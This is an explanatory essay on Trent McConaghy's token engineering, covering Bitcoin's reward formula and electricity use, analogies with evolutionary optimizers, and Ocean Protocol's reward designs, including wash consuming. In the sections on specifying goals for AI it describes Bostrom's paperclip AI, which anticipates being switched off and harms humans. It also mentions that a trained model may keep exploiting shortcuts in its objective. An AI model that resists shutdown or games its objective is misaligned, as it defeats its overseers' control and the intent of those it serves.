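# Trent McConaghy's Token Engineering: Designing Incentives as an Optimization Problem

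## Token rewards as an objective function

Token engineering is the design of systems that pay people in digital tokens for particular kinds of work. Trent McConaghy, a Canadian electrical engineer and entrepreneur, proposed it as a discipline in 2018. He started from the idea that a system's rule for handing out tokens works as an objective function, the quantity that an optimization program tries to maximize or minimize. If he is right, people who build optimizers already know a good deal about designing token systems.

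A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers keep jointly and no one owns. The computers extend it in batches called blocks, each of which refers back to the one before. A token is a unit on that record that people can own, transfer and earn. Many blockchains attract the labour needed to keep the record by offering a block reward, which is a payment of tokens at each step to whoever did the work the rules specify. Bitcoin is the oldest example. Its "miners" use computers to guess solutions to a numerical puzzle, and the first miner to find one adds the next block and collects newly issued bitcoin (BTC). The number of guesses per second is the hash rate. A token system is any network whose participants earn tokens for doing what its rules reward. McConaghy calls this a "tokenized ecosystem".

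### From chip design to tokens

McConaghy worked in circuit design before he turned to token design. According to the autobiographical note in KuppingerCole's *Trent McConaghy*, he did AI research for national defense as an undergraduate in the 1990s and in 1998 began work on his first company, ADA (Analog Design Automation). Synopsys, a large maker of chip-design software, bought it in 2004. That year he started Solido, which dealt with manufacturing variation. Transistors differ slightly when they leave the factory, so a circuit that works on paper may fail in some fraction of the chips. When it announced that it was buying Solido, Siemens (2017) said more than 40 major companies were using the software in production. Both firms sold optimizers, programs that search a very large space of possible designs for ones that meet a specification.

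His third venture produced ascribe (2013), a platform for registering ownership of digital art; BigchainDB (2015), a database with blockchain features; and Ocean Protocol (2017), a network for sharing and selling data.

McConaghy makes the argument in three linked essays from 2018. In *Can Blockchains Go Rogue?* he describes blockchains as "incentive machines". Whoever writes the reward rule can get strangers to do things by paying them, and the hard part is specifying exactly what they should do, a problem he knew from circuit design and saw again in AI. *Towards a Practice of Token Engineering* defines the field as "the theory, practice and tools to analyze, design, and verify tokenized ecosystems", compares token systems with optimizers, and proposes a design procedure that begins with written goals. *Token Engineering Case Studies* applies these ideas to Bitcoin and Ocean. McConaghy credits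 Simon de la Rouviere, a blockchain developer, with first seeing the central idea, that block rewards act as an objective. The name "token engineering" does seem to be McConaghy's own, as Dhaliwal (2018), in *Introducing the 3 Ds of Token Ecosystem Creation*, credits him with coining it.

McConaghy chose the word "engineering" over several economic-sounding alternatives, which he thought better suited to the study of prices and valuations. He was drawn to the rigour of engineers, who analyze, design and verify with tools that connect theory to practice, and to their sense of responsibility. In his first week of engineering studies, a professor showed the class film of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, which twisted apart in the wind in 1940. Canadian engineering graduates also receive an iron ring that, by legend, comes from the metal of a collapsed bridge. McConaghy attributes the Tacoma Narrows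 collapse to resonance, meaning that gusts arrived in time with the bridge's natural swing. Physics Today's *The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapse* recounts that later authors rejected this explanation, and that in 1991 two engineers, K. Yusuf Billah and Robert Scanlan, traced the failure to a wind-driven amplification of the deck's twisting. The lesson still holds, because on either account the designers had allowed for wind but missed how the deck would respond to it.

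The term "token engineering" has since narrowed somewhat. In *Designing a Token Economy*, Kivilo, Norta and colleagues (2026) describe token engineering in practice as mostly simulation, stress testing and parameter tuning for an existing design. They note that this work typically assumes someone has already specified the system's goals, its participants and who decides what. McConaghy's definition also includes that earlier stage, and his comparison with optimizers starts there.

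### The comparison with evolutionary algorithms

An optimization problem consists of objectives, which are things to maximize or minimize, and constraints, which any acceptable solution must meet. An evolutionary algorithm, one method for solving such problems, keeps a population of candidate solutions and gives each a score, called its "fitness". It then picks the better candidates as parents, makes new ones by blending two parents (crossover) or randomly altering one (mutation), and repeats the process. McConaghy thinks token systems resemble evolutionary algorithms more than any other optimizer, because in both cases many agents search at once and nobody directs them individually.

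McConaghy compares token systems with evolutionary algorithms point by point, starting with goals. A token system might reward participants under the objective "maximize hash rate", while an evolutionary algorithm training a neural network might have the objective "minimize error". The token system might be constrained by a minimum stake, which is the number of tokens a participant must lock up before taking part, and the neural network by a fixed number of layers. Either kind of system can have several objectives, or only constraints.

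A goal is useful only if progress toward it can be measured. An evolutionary algorithm that designs circuits can test each candidate in a simulator, which solves the circuit's equations, and anyone can check the answer against the basic laws of current and voltage. A token system relies on proofs. A Bitcoin miner submits a number that solves a puzzle, and every other computer on the network can instantly confirm that it does, without having to trust the miner.

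McConaghy compares the agents in an evolutionary algorithm with those in Bitcoin, though here the two systems start to look less alike. In an evolutionary algorithm, an agent is a candidate solution, such as a list of 10,000 neural-network weights, and its "actions" amount to surviving and having variants made from it. In Bitcoin, the agents are miners, who will do whatever earns rewards. Some design their own chips, and others pool their computers. The rules contain no special roles for banks, companies or governments, and McConaghy thinks this keeps the design simple because the system need not model everyone who might take part.

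Both systems also have a clock, which ticks once per generation in an evolutionary algorithm and once per block in a blockchain. Scoring and rewarding happen once per tick. Some evolutionary algorithms replace one individual at a time instead of a whole generation, and McConaghy compares these to networks such as Stellar and Iota, which process transactions more continuously.

The last point of comparison is reward and punishment. A token system can pay block rewards and "slash" a stake, which means confiscating some of the tokens that a misbehaving participant has locked up. Rewards express the objective, and slashing enforces some of the constraints. An evolutionary algorithm rewards and punishes candidates only through its choice of parents. In tournament selection, it draws two candidates at random and keeps the better one. In roulette-wheel selection, each candidate's chance of becoming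 a parent is proportional to its fitness.

Gradient-based optimizers, which train most neural networks, calculate how to change each adjustable number in a candidate to improve its score, then make those changes. Bitcoin can't adjust a mining company this way. It can only pay the company or not, and a network that could control its members directly would no longer be decentralized. McConaghy prefers to compare Bitcoin to an evolutionary algorithm because that also needs only a score for each candidate, not a derivative. The comparison describes the network well but fits the miners less well, since any miner can work out from the published rule what one more machine would earn and adjust accordingly, much as a gradient-based method would.

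### Bitcoin's reward formula

Bitcoin is the simplest case to put through this frame. Its objective, as McConaghy reads it, is to maximize the security of the network. Security here means that nobody can cheaply rewrite past transactions, and hash rate stands in for it, because a would-be forger has to outcompute the honest miners. The reward rule therefore pays for hash rate:

E(Rᵢ) ∝ Hᵢ × T

E(Rᵢ) is the reward miner i can expect in one block interval, Hᵢ is that miner's hash rate, and T is the number of tokens the network issues in that interval. T was 12.5 BTC when McConaghy wrote. It halves about every four years, and BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026) gives the present figure as 3.125 BTC.

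The proportionality sign doesn't show that a miner's reward also depends on the other miners' hash rates. *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards* (Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden, 2019) gives the full rule, which is that a miner's expected share of the block reward is that miner's hash rate divided by the total hash rate of all miners. The reward is fixed, and miners compete for shares of it. Roulette-wheel selection uses the same fraction with fitness in place of hash rate, so the resemblance to evolutionary algorithms here is more than a loose analogy.

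Some numbers help. Bitcoin aims for a block every ten minutes, or 144 a day, which at 3.125 BTC each makes 450 BTC a day. A miner with 1% of the total hash rate can expect 4.5 BTC a day, from an average of 1.44 blocks, and will still find nothing at all on almost a quarter of days. A miner with 0.01% can expect 0.045 BTC a day but will never see a payment of that size. The chance of winning at least one block on a given day is 1 − 0.9999¹⁴⁴, about 1.4%, and the average wait for a win is 69 days. (Real days deviate a little from the target. In the two weeks to 27 November 2026 blocks came at 154.9 a day, according to BTC Mining Markets, and transaction fees added 0.61% to the reward. Every 2,016 blocks the network makes the puzzle harder or easier to bring the pace back to ten minutes.)

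McConaghy argues that holding a lottery is more efficient than paying every miner a little each time. With a single winner per block, Bitcoin does not have to track how much work each miner did or send thousands of small payments, and a simpler system also gives attackers fewer targets. The drawback is that small miners' income is very irregular. Mining pools mostly solve this by combining their members' hash rate and dividing the winnings in proportion to what each contributed. Suppose the 0.01% miner joins a pool with a tenth of the total hash rate. The pool wins about 14 blocks a day, give or take four. The miner still averages 0.045 BTC a day, before the pool's fee, but the income now arrives daily and varies by about a quarter. McConaghy admires the fact that Bitcoin never had to provide this service itself.

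McConaghy thinks Bitcoin has done "incredibly well" by its own objective. People have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on custom chips and mining farms to earn the reward, and the mining uses a great deal of electricity.

### Miners are not a population

Unlike the lists of weights in an evolving population, miners can plan. They read the reward rule and look for the most profitable way to satisfy it, including ways its author did not have in mind. Mechanism design, the branch of economics that starts from such people, designs rules so that self-interested participants produce a wanted outcome.

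It adds foresight, among other things. In an attack called selfish mining, a miner gives up some revenue now by splitting the chain into competing versions, expecting to earn more later. Chen and colleagues cite it as the best-studied kind of strategic behaviour in Bitcoin. An evolutionary algorithm has no equivalent, because selection acts on a candidate's current score.

Another is false identities and collusion, which explain the shape of Bitcoin's formula far better than "maximize hash rate" does. That objective alone gives an engineer no reason to prefer Bitcoin's proportional rule to one that pays by the square or the square root of hash rate. Suppose the network paid in proportion to the square. Three miners with hash rates of 1, 1 and 2 would get a sixth, a sixth and two thirds of the reward. If the two small ones merged, their combined share would rise from a third to a half, so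 everyone would merge. If the network paid by the square root, two miners with hash rates of 4 would each get half, but one could register as four miners with 1 each and take two thirds. Chen and colleagues prove that, for miners who care only about average income, the proportional rule is the only one that pays out the whole reward, never charges anyone, treats all miners alike and makes neither splitting nor merging profitable.

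Chen and colleagues also consider miners who dislike risk, as most presumably do, and find that when a lottery decides who gets the reward, the only rule with those properties is to pay nobody. Some miners will always gain by teaming up. McConaghy treats mining pools as a convenience that the market supplied on its own, whereas Chen and colleagues treat them as a form of collusion that the design makes unavoidable. In principle, the network could instead collect many solutions to an easier puzzle, estimate each miner's hash rate from them and split every reward accordingly. This would do a pool's work inside the protocol and remove the motive to form one, but it would also bring back the record-keeping and small payments that McConaghy was glad to avoid.

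Miners can also leave, and the price of the token they earn changes, but the reward formula includes neither fact. The economist Eric Budish bases his analysis on both. *The Economic Limits of Bitcoin and the Blockchain* (Budish, 2018) sets two conditions that the network's computing power must satisfy in equilibrium. First, miners make zero profit. They compete for the prize until their spending on mining matches their earnings, so the hash rate depends on the token's price and the cost of computing as well as on the number of tokens issued. Second, attacking the system must be unprofitable. *Trust at Scale* (Budish, 2023) concludes that the cost of security has to grow in proportion to the value of a potential attack, but the objective "maximize hash rate" doesn't specify how much hash rate would be enough.

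The value of the reward depends on the market as well as the formula. Between 29 October and 27 November 2026, the price of a bitcoin fell from $81,287 to $59,864, according to BTC Mining Markets. This cut the value of a standard day's 450 BTC from about $36.6 million to $26.9 million, although the reward rule did not change. The hash rate dropped enough in the first half of that period for the network to ease the puzzle by 9%, then recovered most of the loss in the second half, while the price was still falling. Budish's condition describes an equilibrium, and over a few weeks the hash rate evidently tracks the value of the reward only loosely.

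McConaghy himself raises a further difference. Paying people for something can spoil it by changing their motives, whereas a list of weights has no motives for selection to change. He cites evidence from education that external rewards weaken children's own motivation to learn, and warns that if a network paid people for their reputation, they would game it.

McConaghy would already have known this in outline. He grants that mechanism design is, in theory, the right field for designing token incentives, with Nobel-level work behind it. In practice, he argues, academic economists hardly ever get to deploy an economy, and the nearest cases he can think of are video games and public policy. He says optimization specialists, himself included, have been shipping working systems for years. He adds that mechanism design becomes optimization design once one imposes "a few practical constraints",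 but he does not list them.

The complaint was too sweeping. Sixteen years earlier, Roth's *The Economist as Engineer* (2002) had drawn on the market that places new American doctors in their first jobs and on auctions of radio spectrum. Economists helped design both, and governments or professions actually used them. Roth even called for an engineering approach, arguing that a market designer has to deal with every complication and not only the main features. McConaghy also appeals to experience with circuits, which, unlike people, do not look for loopholes in the specification. He concedes that chips are closed systems and that humans make an economy much messier to model. The part of his trade that carries over is its method of writing down the goals, trying a design, seeing how it goes wrong and revising it.

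Others soon added the missing players to their models. *Token Economics in Real-Life* (2019) attributes token engineering's advantage over the economists' approach to simulation, which can handle many kinds of stakeholder at once where no neat formula exists. It models its own token system as a differential game, a contest in which the state of the system changes over time according to known equations. In *Engineering Token Economy with System Modeling*, Zhang (2019) simulated miners who serve a platform and users who buy the service, then added speculative swings in the token's price to see how they affected the network. McConaghy has also changed the order of his own recipe. In the abstract of his July 2024 talk, *Zero to Millions in Months*, he starts with setting up a game and making it easy to play, then moves to incentives and finally to optimization.

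## The parallel with specifying goals for AI

McConaghy spent several years writing software that invented analog circuits, such as amplifiers. In *Can Blockchains Go Rogue?*, he recalls that one run returned circuits with wires that led nowhere, so he added a constraint that every junction must have more than one connection. The next run met that constraint but put a hundred times too much current through one wire, enough to destroy the circuit. He fixed that, ran the program again and found another fault. After a dozen or so constraints, he was tired of it. He calls the experience "AI whack-a-mole", after the arcade game in which another mole pops up each time the player hits one.

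McConaghy had written about the problem in academic terms long before, with Gielen, in *Genetic Programming in Industrial Analog CAD* (2005). They define a "cheat" as a design that measures well but turns out to be useless on inspection, for instance because nobody could build it. They add that programs that invent whole structures search far more designs than programs that only adjust component sizes, and so are more prone to cheats. A more realistic score would have helped, but they estimated that testing 100 million candidates against manufacturing variation, operating conditions and the effects of physical layout would take 152 years on a thousand computers of the day.

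McConaghy writes that he escaped "by implicitly capturing intent", but he doesn't explain how. His research papers suggest an answer. He and colleagues in Leuven built a program called MOJITO, which assembles circuits only from building blocks that expert designers already trust. *Trustworthy Genetic Programming-Based Synthesis of Analog Circuit Topologies* (McConaghy, Palmers and colleagues, 2011) calls these circuits "trustworthy by construction". McConaghy's patent, *Trustworthy structural synthesis and expert knowledge extraction* (2013), explains how the blocks nest. An atomic block is a single part such as a resistor, a compound block wires smaller blocks together, and a flexible block is a slot that any of several alternatives can fill. An evolutionary algorithm chooses the alternatives and the component sizes. The first version, which McConaghy, Palmers and colleagues presented in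 *Simultaneous Multi-Topology Multi-Objective Sizing Across Thousands of Analog Circuit Topologies*, covered 3,528 amplifier structures, and the 2011 version covered more than 100,000.

So capturing intent implicitly seems to have meant searching only among trusted blocks. Nobody has to write a rule against dangling wires if no arrangement of the blocks leaves a wire dangling. Component sizes still vary, though, and the program checks them against explicit constraints. McConaghy reports that restricting the search with a grammar, a set of rules for which parts may go where, also cut the running time of his circuit synthesis by a factor of 1,000.

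In exchange, the method gave up novelty. According to the patent, it handles only problems that circuit designers have already worked on. A variant in McConaghy, Palmers and colleagues' *Genetic Programming with Reuse of Known Designs* (2007) allowed new structures but tracked each departure from the trusted designs. Circuit researchers still face the same choice. *AnalogToBi* (2026) criticizes methods built on predefined blocks because they can produce only combinations of those blocks. *SPECS* (2026) builds circuits more freely, one piece at a time, but needs wiring constraints to keep them valid.

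### From paperclips to Bitcoin

McConaghy's essay moves from circuits to blockchains by an argument that one can set out like this:

1. An optimizer maximizes the objective its designer wrote down, whatever the designer meant.
2. Designers leave out important constraints, because these are hard to foresee and hard to state.
3. A system with a badly specified goal and vast resources could therefore do enormous harm, even if it is stupid.
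4. People can unplug a system that one party controls, but not a decentralized one.
5. Bitcoin is decentralized, and its objective drives it to use more and more electricity.

He concludes that Bitcoin may have "gone rogue", and that anyone who builds a token system needs sound engineering to get the incentives right.

McConaghy illustrates the danger of a badly specified goal with a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible works out that humans might switch it off, which would mean fewer paperclips, and that human bodies contain atoms it could use. Its designers left out the constraint "don't destroy humanity", and McConaghy points out that nobody quite knows how to write that constraint.

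In Bostrom's thought experiment, the AI is hard to stop because it is clever enough to anticipate the off switch. McConaghy's version can be as simple as a reward formula and still be hard to stop, because it has no single off switch and it pays people to keep it running. He quotes the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, who called Bitcoin a new form of life that would survive even if a nuclear war destroyed half the planet. All the intelligence involved comes from the people who keep Bitcoin running for their own reasons.

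"Can't be unplugged" is also a little too strong. Someone who controls most of the computing power can rewrite recent transactions, and might do so just to destroy confidence in the currency. Budish estimated the running cost of such an attack at $4 million to $250 million in 2023 values, depending on the scenario. The attacker would probably also need to buy specialized mining machines, which would become worthless if the currency collapsed. This could raise the cost by three or four orders of magnitude, though a large government could perhaps still afford it.

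### The electricity forecast

McConaghy's main evidence that Bitcoin had gone rogue was that its electricity use was "on track to overtake USA by July 2019". The forecast seems to come from *Bitcoin Could Cost Us Our Clean-Energy Future*, by the meteorologist and climate writer Eric Holthaus (2017). Holthaus put the network's consumption at 31 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year and said that figure was growing by about 0.45 TWh every day. On that trend, he wrote, Bitcoin would use more electricity than the United States by July 2019 and as much as the whole world by February 2020.

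A steady 0.45 TWh a day would have brought the total to only about 290 TWh by July 2019. SQ Magazine, citing Statista, gives US consumption as 3,990 TWh a year. To reach that from 31 TWh in nineteen months, Bitcoin's use would have had to double seven times, or about once every twelve weeks. Holthaus wrote that this growth "simply can't continue". McConaghy repeated the date in two essays without that qualification.

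It did not come close. *Bitcoin energy use*, a commentary by the International Energy Agency, estimates that mining used about 45 TWh in 2018 and 29 TWh in the first half of 2019. At an annual rate, the second figure is about 1.5% of US consumption. The latest preliminary estimate from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which The Energy Mag reported in *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix*, is about 190 TWh a year as of December 2025. That is just under 5% of the US total, more than six years after the predicted date. Van Rooyen (2026) gives a lower figure of 138 TWh in *Remember when bitcoin was killing the planet?*, but this matches Cambridge's older figure for June 2024.

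The extrapolation ignored what miners get for their electricity. Budish writes his zero-profit condition as

N\* × c = p

N\* is the amount of computing power on the network in equilibrium, c is the cost of running one unit of it for the time it takes to produce a block, and p is the value of the block reward. If the network has less computing power than N\*, mining is profitable and more people join. If it has more, miners lose money and some leave. Total spending therefore tends toward the value of the reward. Since c includes the cost of machines as well as electricity, the electricity bill in equilibrium must be smaller than the reward.

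One can put rough numbers on this limit. When Holthaus wrote, a bitcoin cost almost $12,000 and miners were earning 1,800 new bitcoins a day, worth about $7.9 billion a year. At five cents per kilowatt-hour, a price that one widely cited index assumes, that would buy 158 TWh if miners spent every cent on electricity. Buying as much as the United States uses would cost about $200 billion a year, which would have required a bitcoin price of over $300,000. Since then the reward has halved twice, so the same feat would now take a price of about $1.2 million, some twenty times the price in late November 2026. (Transaction fees, which these sums leave out, would lower the required prices somewhat.)

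Under Budish's condition, the ceiling on miners' spending rises with the price of bitcoin, so if the price goes up tenfold, miners can afford to spend ten times as much. More efficient machines don't necessarily save electricity. The IEA reports that by 2019 the latest mining chips were about a million times more energy-efficient than the processors miners used in 2009. Miners used the improvement to make more guesses.

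McConaghy also wrongly included electricity usage when he described Bitcoin's objective as maximizing security "by maximizing hash rate, by maximizing electricity usage". The reward formula pays for hash rate, and electricity is a cost that every miner tries to cut. Unlike a paperclip maximizer, which would keep making paperclips regardless of expense, miners stop when mining is unprofitable, and they will sell their electricity to someone else if that pays better.

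Many Bitcoin miners are now moving to AI. In *Where AI meets blockchain*, Wu (2026) found that 11 publicly traded mining companies had committed about 2,700 megawatts of power capacity to AI, enough to have supplied 10–16% of Bitcoin's computing power. The network's average hash rate fell by about 8% between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, though Wu thinks the move to AI is probably only one of several causes.

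The Cambridge figures can't independently prove Budish's condition, because they rely on an assumption close to it. Nobody can meter the whole network, so the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Methodology* infers electricity use from the hash rate and a set of real machines, assuming that miners run only profitable hardware. Still, no plausible error in the estimate would bring Bitcoin's electricity use close to that of the US.

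A weaker version of McConaghy's charge holds. Bitcoin uses a great deal of electricity, the amount follows the price of the currency, and nobody decided that security was worth this much electricity. "Use no more energy than necessary" is a constraint a designer can easily forget. But economists already call a cost that falls on people outside a transaction an externality, and governments have long dealt with externalities through taxes and regulation.

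### Changing the objective

Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency network, is a test of the claim that people can't stop such a system. It used to pay miners for computing power, as Bitcoin does. In 2019 the IEA estimated that Ethereum used about a third as much electricity as Bitcoin, or roughly 15 TWh a year based on 2018 figures. In 2022 Ethereum switched to proof of stake, under which participants earn the right to add blocks by staking tokens instead of computing. It now uses 7.87 GWh a year, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New report maps Ethereum's climate footprint with new precision* (2026). That is about a two-thousandth of the earlier amount.

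Ethereum kept the broad goal of security but changed the proxy for it from computing power to locked-up tokens. Miners had been working for the reward, so most of the electricity use ended when the reward did. McConaghy had described the method for making such a change in 2018, when he wrote that a community could alter an objective or add a constraint through a "hard fork", a change of rules that participants must adopt to stay on the same network.

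Ethereum's switch was slow, however. The IEA commentary shows that its founder had already announced the plan by 2019. Bitcoin still uses mining, and its miners have good reason to resist a change because their chips are useless for almost anything else. No one can simply switch off a decentralized network, but its users can move to different rules if enough of them agree. Whether they will agree is a political question that McConaghy's essay on rogue blockchains does not discuss.

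### Paying people and training models

Bitcoin is a poor example of an optimizer out of control, and a token rule also works differently from AI training. The rule pays people who already have aims, such as making money, and leaves those aims mostly unchanged. Training changes the model itself by adjusting its internal numbers until its behavior scores well. When Ethereum stopped paying for mining, the mining stopped, but a model that has learned to take shortcuts may keep taking them after its developers stop scoring it. Developers can retrain the model, though, which is an option token designers don't have with miners.

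McConaghy's parallel would hold best for a model that had come to care about the score itself, because it would presumably look for loopholes much as a miner does. But a system can exploit a bad specification without motives, as his circuit program did when it returned circuits that cheated. Motives make the problem worse because a miner can study the rule and deliberately look for gaps.

MOJITO limits the search to combinations of trusted blocks, so the designer doesn't have to write down every constraint and the program doesn't have to understand what the designer wants. McConaghy could trust the blocks because engineers had manufactured and tested them many times.

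This solution doesn't transfer easily to tokens. A protocol can restrict which transactions it accepts, but it can't stop people from inventing new strategies outside it or train them to care about the designer's intent. McConaghy's closest equivalent is a catalogue of reusable token designs, which he compares to the standard building blocks of circuit design. In 2018 most of these designs were new, and few had been tested nearly as thoroughly as circuit blocks.

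### Payment and motivation

McConaghy's worry that payment can spoil people's motives rests on the distinction between extrinsic motivation, which comes from an outside reward, and intrinsic motivation, which comes from the activity itself. Economists call it "crowding out" when extrinsic motivation weakens intrinsic motivation. In the education research that McConaghy cites, rewards also hindered children's independent thinking.

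McConaghy gives reputation as an example of something a network should not pay for. If it did, people would work on looking well regarded, and others could no longer use the rating to decide whom to trust. He advises readers to "Just say no to Whuffie", the reputation currency in a novel by Cory Doctorow. He suggests borrowing from teachers who give pupils choices, apply little pressure and encourage originality. His only concrete proposals for tokens are to make people stake money, which would filter out bad actors, and to use staking to promote successful participants. These may work, but they hardly avoid the problem, because a stake is itself a financial incentive.

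Token networks provide plenty of evidence of gaming. Wu describes io.net, which pays people in tokens for supplying computing power and was flooded with fake devices in 2024. It lists 327,000 registered devices, including those fakes and old registrations, but only about 2,000 to 7,000 are active on a typical day. This supports McConaghy's warning about gaming but offers little evidence about crowding out. To test for crowding out, a researcher would have to compare similar contributors with and without payment, and keep observing them after the payments stopped.

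The answer would matter a good deal to networks that depend on rewards. Wu says that Chutes, a part of the AI network Bittensor, gives its computing providers tokens worth 20 to 40 times its revenue from customers, and Bittensor halved its daily issue of tokens in December 2025. If payment has displaced people's other reasons for contributing, cutting it could leave such a network worse off than if it had never paid them.

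McConaghy thought some goals were safe to pay for, such as "maximize security" and "maximize sharing of data." He wanted Ocean to reward data sharing, but some of its users later bought their own data to collect the tokens.

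## Designing Ocean Protocol's rewards

McConaghy worked out his method while designing Ocean Protocol, the data network he helped start in 2017. According to the project's technical whitepaper (Ocean Protocol Foundation, 2022), AI start-ups have expertise but little data, most established companies have data but little AI expertise, and a few giants such as Google have both. Ocean was meant to address this problem by letting anyone who holds data sell or share it, with extra rewards in the network's own token, OCEAN.

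### Three steps borrowed from optimization

People who build optimizers for a living all work in much the same way, McConaghy writes, and token designers can copy them:

1. Formulate the problem. Write down the objectives and constraints. For a token system, this means asking who will take part, what each of them wants and how someone might attack the network, then turning the answers into things one can measure.
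2. Try an existing solution. An optimization specialist runs a standard algorithm, and a token designer looks for a known pattern. If the result is poor, change the settings or the formulation and try again.
3. Invent something new only if repeated attempts fail, and build it from existing parts where possible.

McConaghy considers formulating a problem an art, because the way it is written can determine whether it is easy or practically unsolvable. He advises rethinking the whole approach if the designer has to keep adding constraints, as in his game of AI whack-a-mole.

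McConaghy's 2018 list of token patterns covers identity, reputation, governance, arbitration, proofs that work was done, and curation (sorting good entries from bad). The Ocean team drew mainly on two curation patterns.

A token-curated registry is a list of approved entries that token holders maintain. *Token-Curated Registry with Citation Graph* (Ito and Tanaka, 2019) calls it a decentralized recommender system for collecting high-quality content. In a prototype for Ocean, described in *Integration of TCRs, CPM and Ocean Tokens with Solidity* (Gong and Argomaniz, 2018), an applicant deposits tokens and a waiting period begins. Anyone who objects can challenge the application, which starts a vote. The winner of the challenge collects tokens, and voters can also claim a reward. People can also challenge entries already on the list.

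A registry gives only a yes or a no. A curation market measures something's popularity by letting people buy stakes in it, at a price set by a formula called a bonding curve. Suppose the price of a stake is 0.01 tokens times the number already sold. The first 100 stakes then cost about 50 tokens, and the next 100 cost about 150. Someone who bought the first 100 could sell them for about 150 tokens once others had bought the next 100, which rewards people for spotting a good dataset early.

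### Ocean's goals and the designs that failed

The Ocean team began serious token design in May 2017 without written goals. McConaghy recalls that they tried ready-made patterns, such as a decentralized marketplace, and struggled. When they asked how a marketplace would help the "data commons" (data that anyone can use for free), they found that it wouldn't, and that a marketplace didn't need its own token either.

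They then stopped to write down their goals. Each design they tried exposed a problem that the goals had missed, so they revised the goals and tried again. McConaghy says he realized only afterwards that they had been following the optimizer's procedure.

The Ocean Protocol team decided that its objective was to "maximize the supply of relevant AI data & services". This covered priced data, free data and computing services, such as those that protect privacy. For both priced and free data, the team asked whether a design gave people reasons to supply more and refer others, and whether it kept out spam. They also asked whether the token was worth more to the network's users than to outside investors.

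The team found more constraints by asking other people how they would attack the system. They named each attack, such as "Data Escapes", "Curation Clones" and the "Elsa & Anna Attack", and changed the design to deal with it. "Data Escapes" presumably refers to someone obtaining a dataset and passing it on without permission. Ocean later partly addressed this with Compute-to-Data, a feature that sends the buyer's program to the data so that private data never leaves its owner's premises.

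McConaghy lists five designs that the team rejected:

1. A decentralized marketplace alone gave nobody a reason to supply free data.
2. A registry of approved participants could not handle spam, since an approved participant could still upload junk.
3. A registry of approved data and services could not handle data escapes.
4. Two registries, one for participants and one for data, could keep out spam but could not tell relevant data from data that was merely acceptable.
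5. A registry of participants with a curation market for data gave nobody a reason to make the data available. People could bet on a dataset without ever serving it to anyone.

This list is the best evidence that the method helped. The first design fails only because the team had written down free data as a goal, and the fifth fails because they had thought about who would deliver the files. But the tests were thought experiments, so a design passed if nobody in the discussion could think of an attack that broke it.

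### The curated proofs market

The chosen design combined a registry of participants with a new pattern, the curated proofs market. No program can objectively measure whether a dataset is good, so Ocean would let people bet on which datasets would be popular. To earn rewards, they would also have to prove they had made the data available when someone requested it.

The expected reward to participant i for dataset j combined four terms:

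- Sᵢⱼ is the participant's stake in the dataset, which McConaghy calls its predicted popularity.
- Dⱼ is how much people actually use the dataset, its "proofed" popularity.
- T is the number of tokens issued, as in Bitcoin's formula.
- Rᵢ is a correction to deter one particular attack, which McConaghy leaves to Ocean's whitepaper to explain.

As in Bitcoin, a lottery would decide who received the tokens.

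Tying the stake to use fixes the problem with the fifth design, because a large bet on data that nobody requests earns nothing. But Dⱼ is much weaker evidence than a Bitcoin miner's proof. Solving Bitcoin's puzzle takes the same computing work regardless of who does it or why, whereas a proof that someone served a file doesn't show why the other party wanted it, or whether there was another party at all. Anyone who buys their own data gets the price back, apart from fees.

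The 2018 prototype was also complicated. Gong and Argomaniz connected the registry, voting system, token and bonding curve, and described the market itself as ongoing work. They warned that deploying so many contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) in one transaction could exceed the network's limit on computation.

### From core contracts to a weekly program

By October 2020, the team had taken the reward rule out of the network's core. In that month's whitepaper, Ocean Protocol said the rule would become Data Farming, a program that staff would run by hand so they could learn quickly. Each week they would calculate everyone's contribution on ordinary computers, pay out the week's budget in proportion, and announce the next week's formula. They would also ask the community for improvements and adjust the formula to discourage "gaming". Ocean Protocol later ran *DF-PY*, its software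 for calculating and paying the rewards, on a schedule.

The change made step two of McConaghy's procedure a weekly routine. It also gave the program an off switch, which he had said a decentralized system lacks. However, participants had to trust the managers to calculate the rewards fairly and not to change the formula for their own benefit.

The tentative formula in the 2020 whitepaper was

RFᵢⱼ = log₁₀(Sᵢⱼ + 1) × log₁₀(Dⱼ + 1)

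RFᵢⱼ is a participant's contribution, Sᵢⱼ is the participant's stake in OCEAN, and Dⱼ is the number of times people used the dataset that week. The logarithms make each extra token or purchase count for less than the one before. Ocean Protocol used logarithms to limit the advantage of very large holders and encourage people to spread their stakes and purchases over more datasets.

The logarithm on stakes lets holders increase their rewards by splitting their tokens across accounts, as one would expect from Chen and colleagues' analysis of Bitcoin. The program counted each blockchain address as a separate participant, and anyone can create more addresses. A holder with 5,000 OCEAN in one account gets a stake factor of 3.7. Five accounts with 1,000 each get 3.0 apiece, or 15 in total, which roughly quadruples the reward.

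By September 2022, the Foundation's whitepaper had dropped both logarithms and gave the initial rule as

RFᵢⱼ = Sᵢⱼ × Dⱼ

Participants now gain nothing by splitting a stake. Suppose the week's budget is 12,000 OCEAN. Participant A stakes 1,000 on a dataset that people buy 50 times, and B stakes 5,000 on one bought twice. A's contribution is 1,000 × 50 = 50,000 and B's is 5,000 × 2 = 10,000, so A receives 10,000 OCEAN and B receives 2,000. A earns more for backing the more useful dataset, even though B staked five times as much.

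Removing the logarithms fixed the problem of split accounts but made fake purchases more rewarding. Suppose B also published the second dataset and buys it another 98 times. B's contribution rises to 500,000 and B's reward to about 10,900 OCEAN, while A's reward falls to about 1,100. Under the logarithmic rule, the same purchases would have raised B's reward only from about 3,100 to 7,100.

### Teaching everyone to cheat

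Ocean calls this trick wash consuming. Ocean Protocol's *Quickstart*, a guide for programmers, describes it as unhealthy for the network in the long term and then explains how to do it, with working code. The stated reason was that, in fairness, everyone should at least be able to wash consume until it stopped being profitable.

By then the formula had changed again and used data consume volume, which is the price of a dataset multiplied by the number of purchases. Each dataset received a share of the budget in proportion to its volume, and the people who had staked on it divided that share. To stake, they locked up OCEAN for up to four years and received veOCEAN, which they could assign to datasets.

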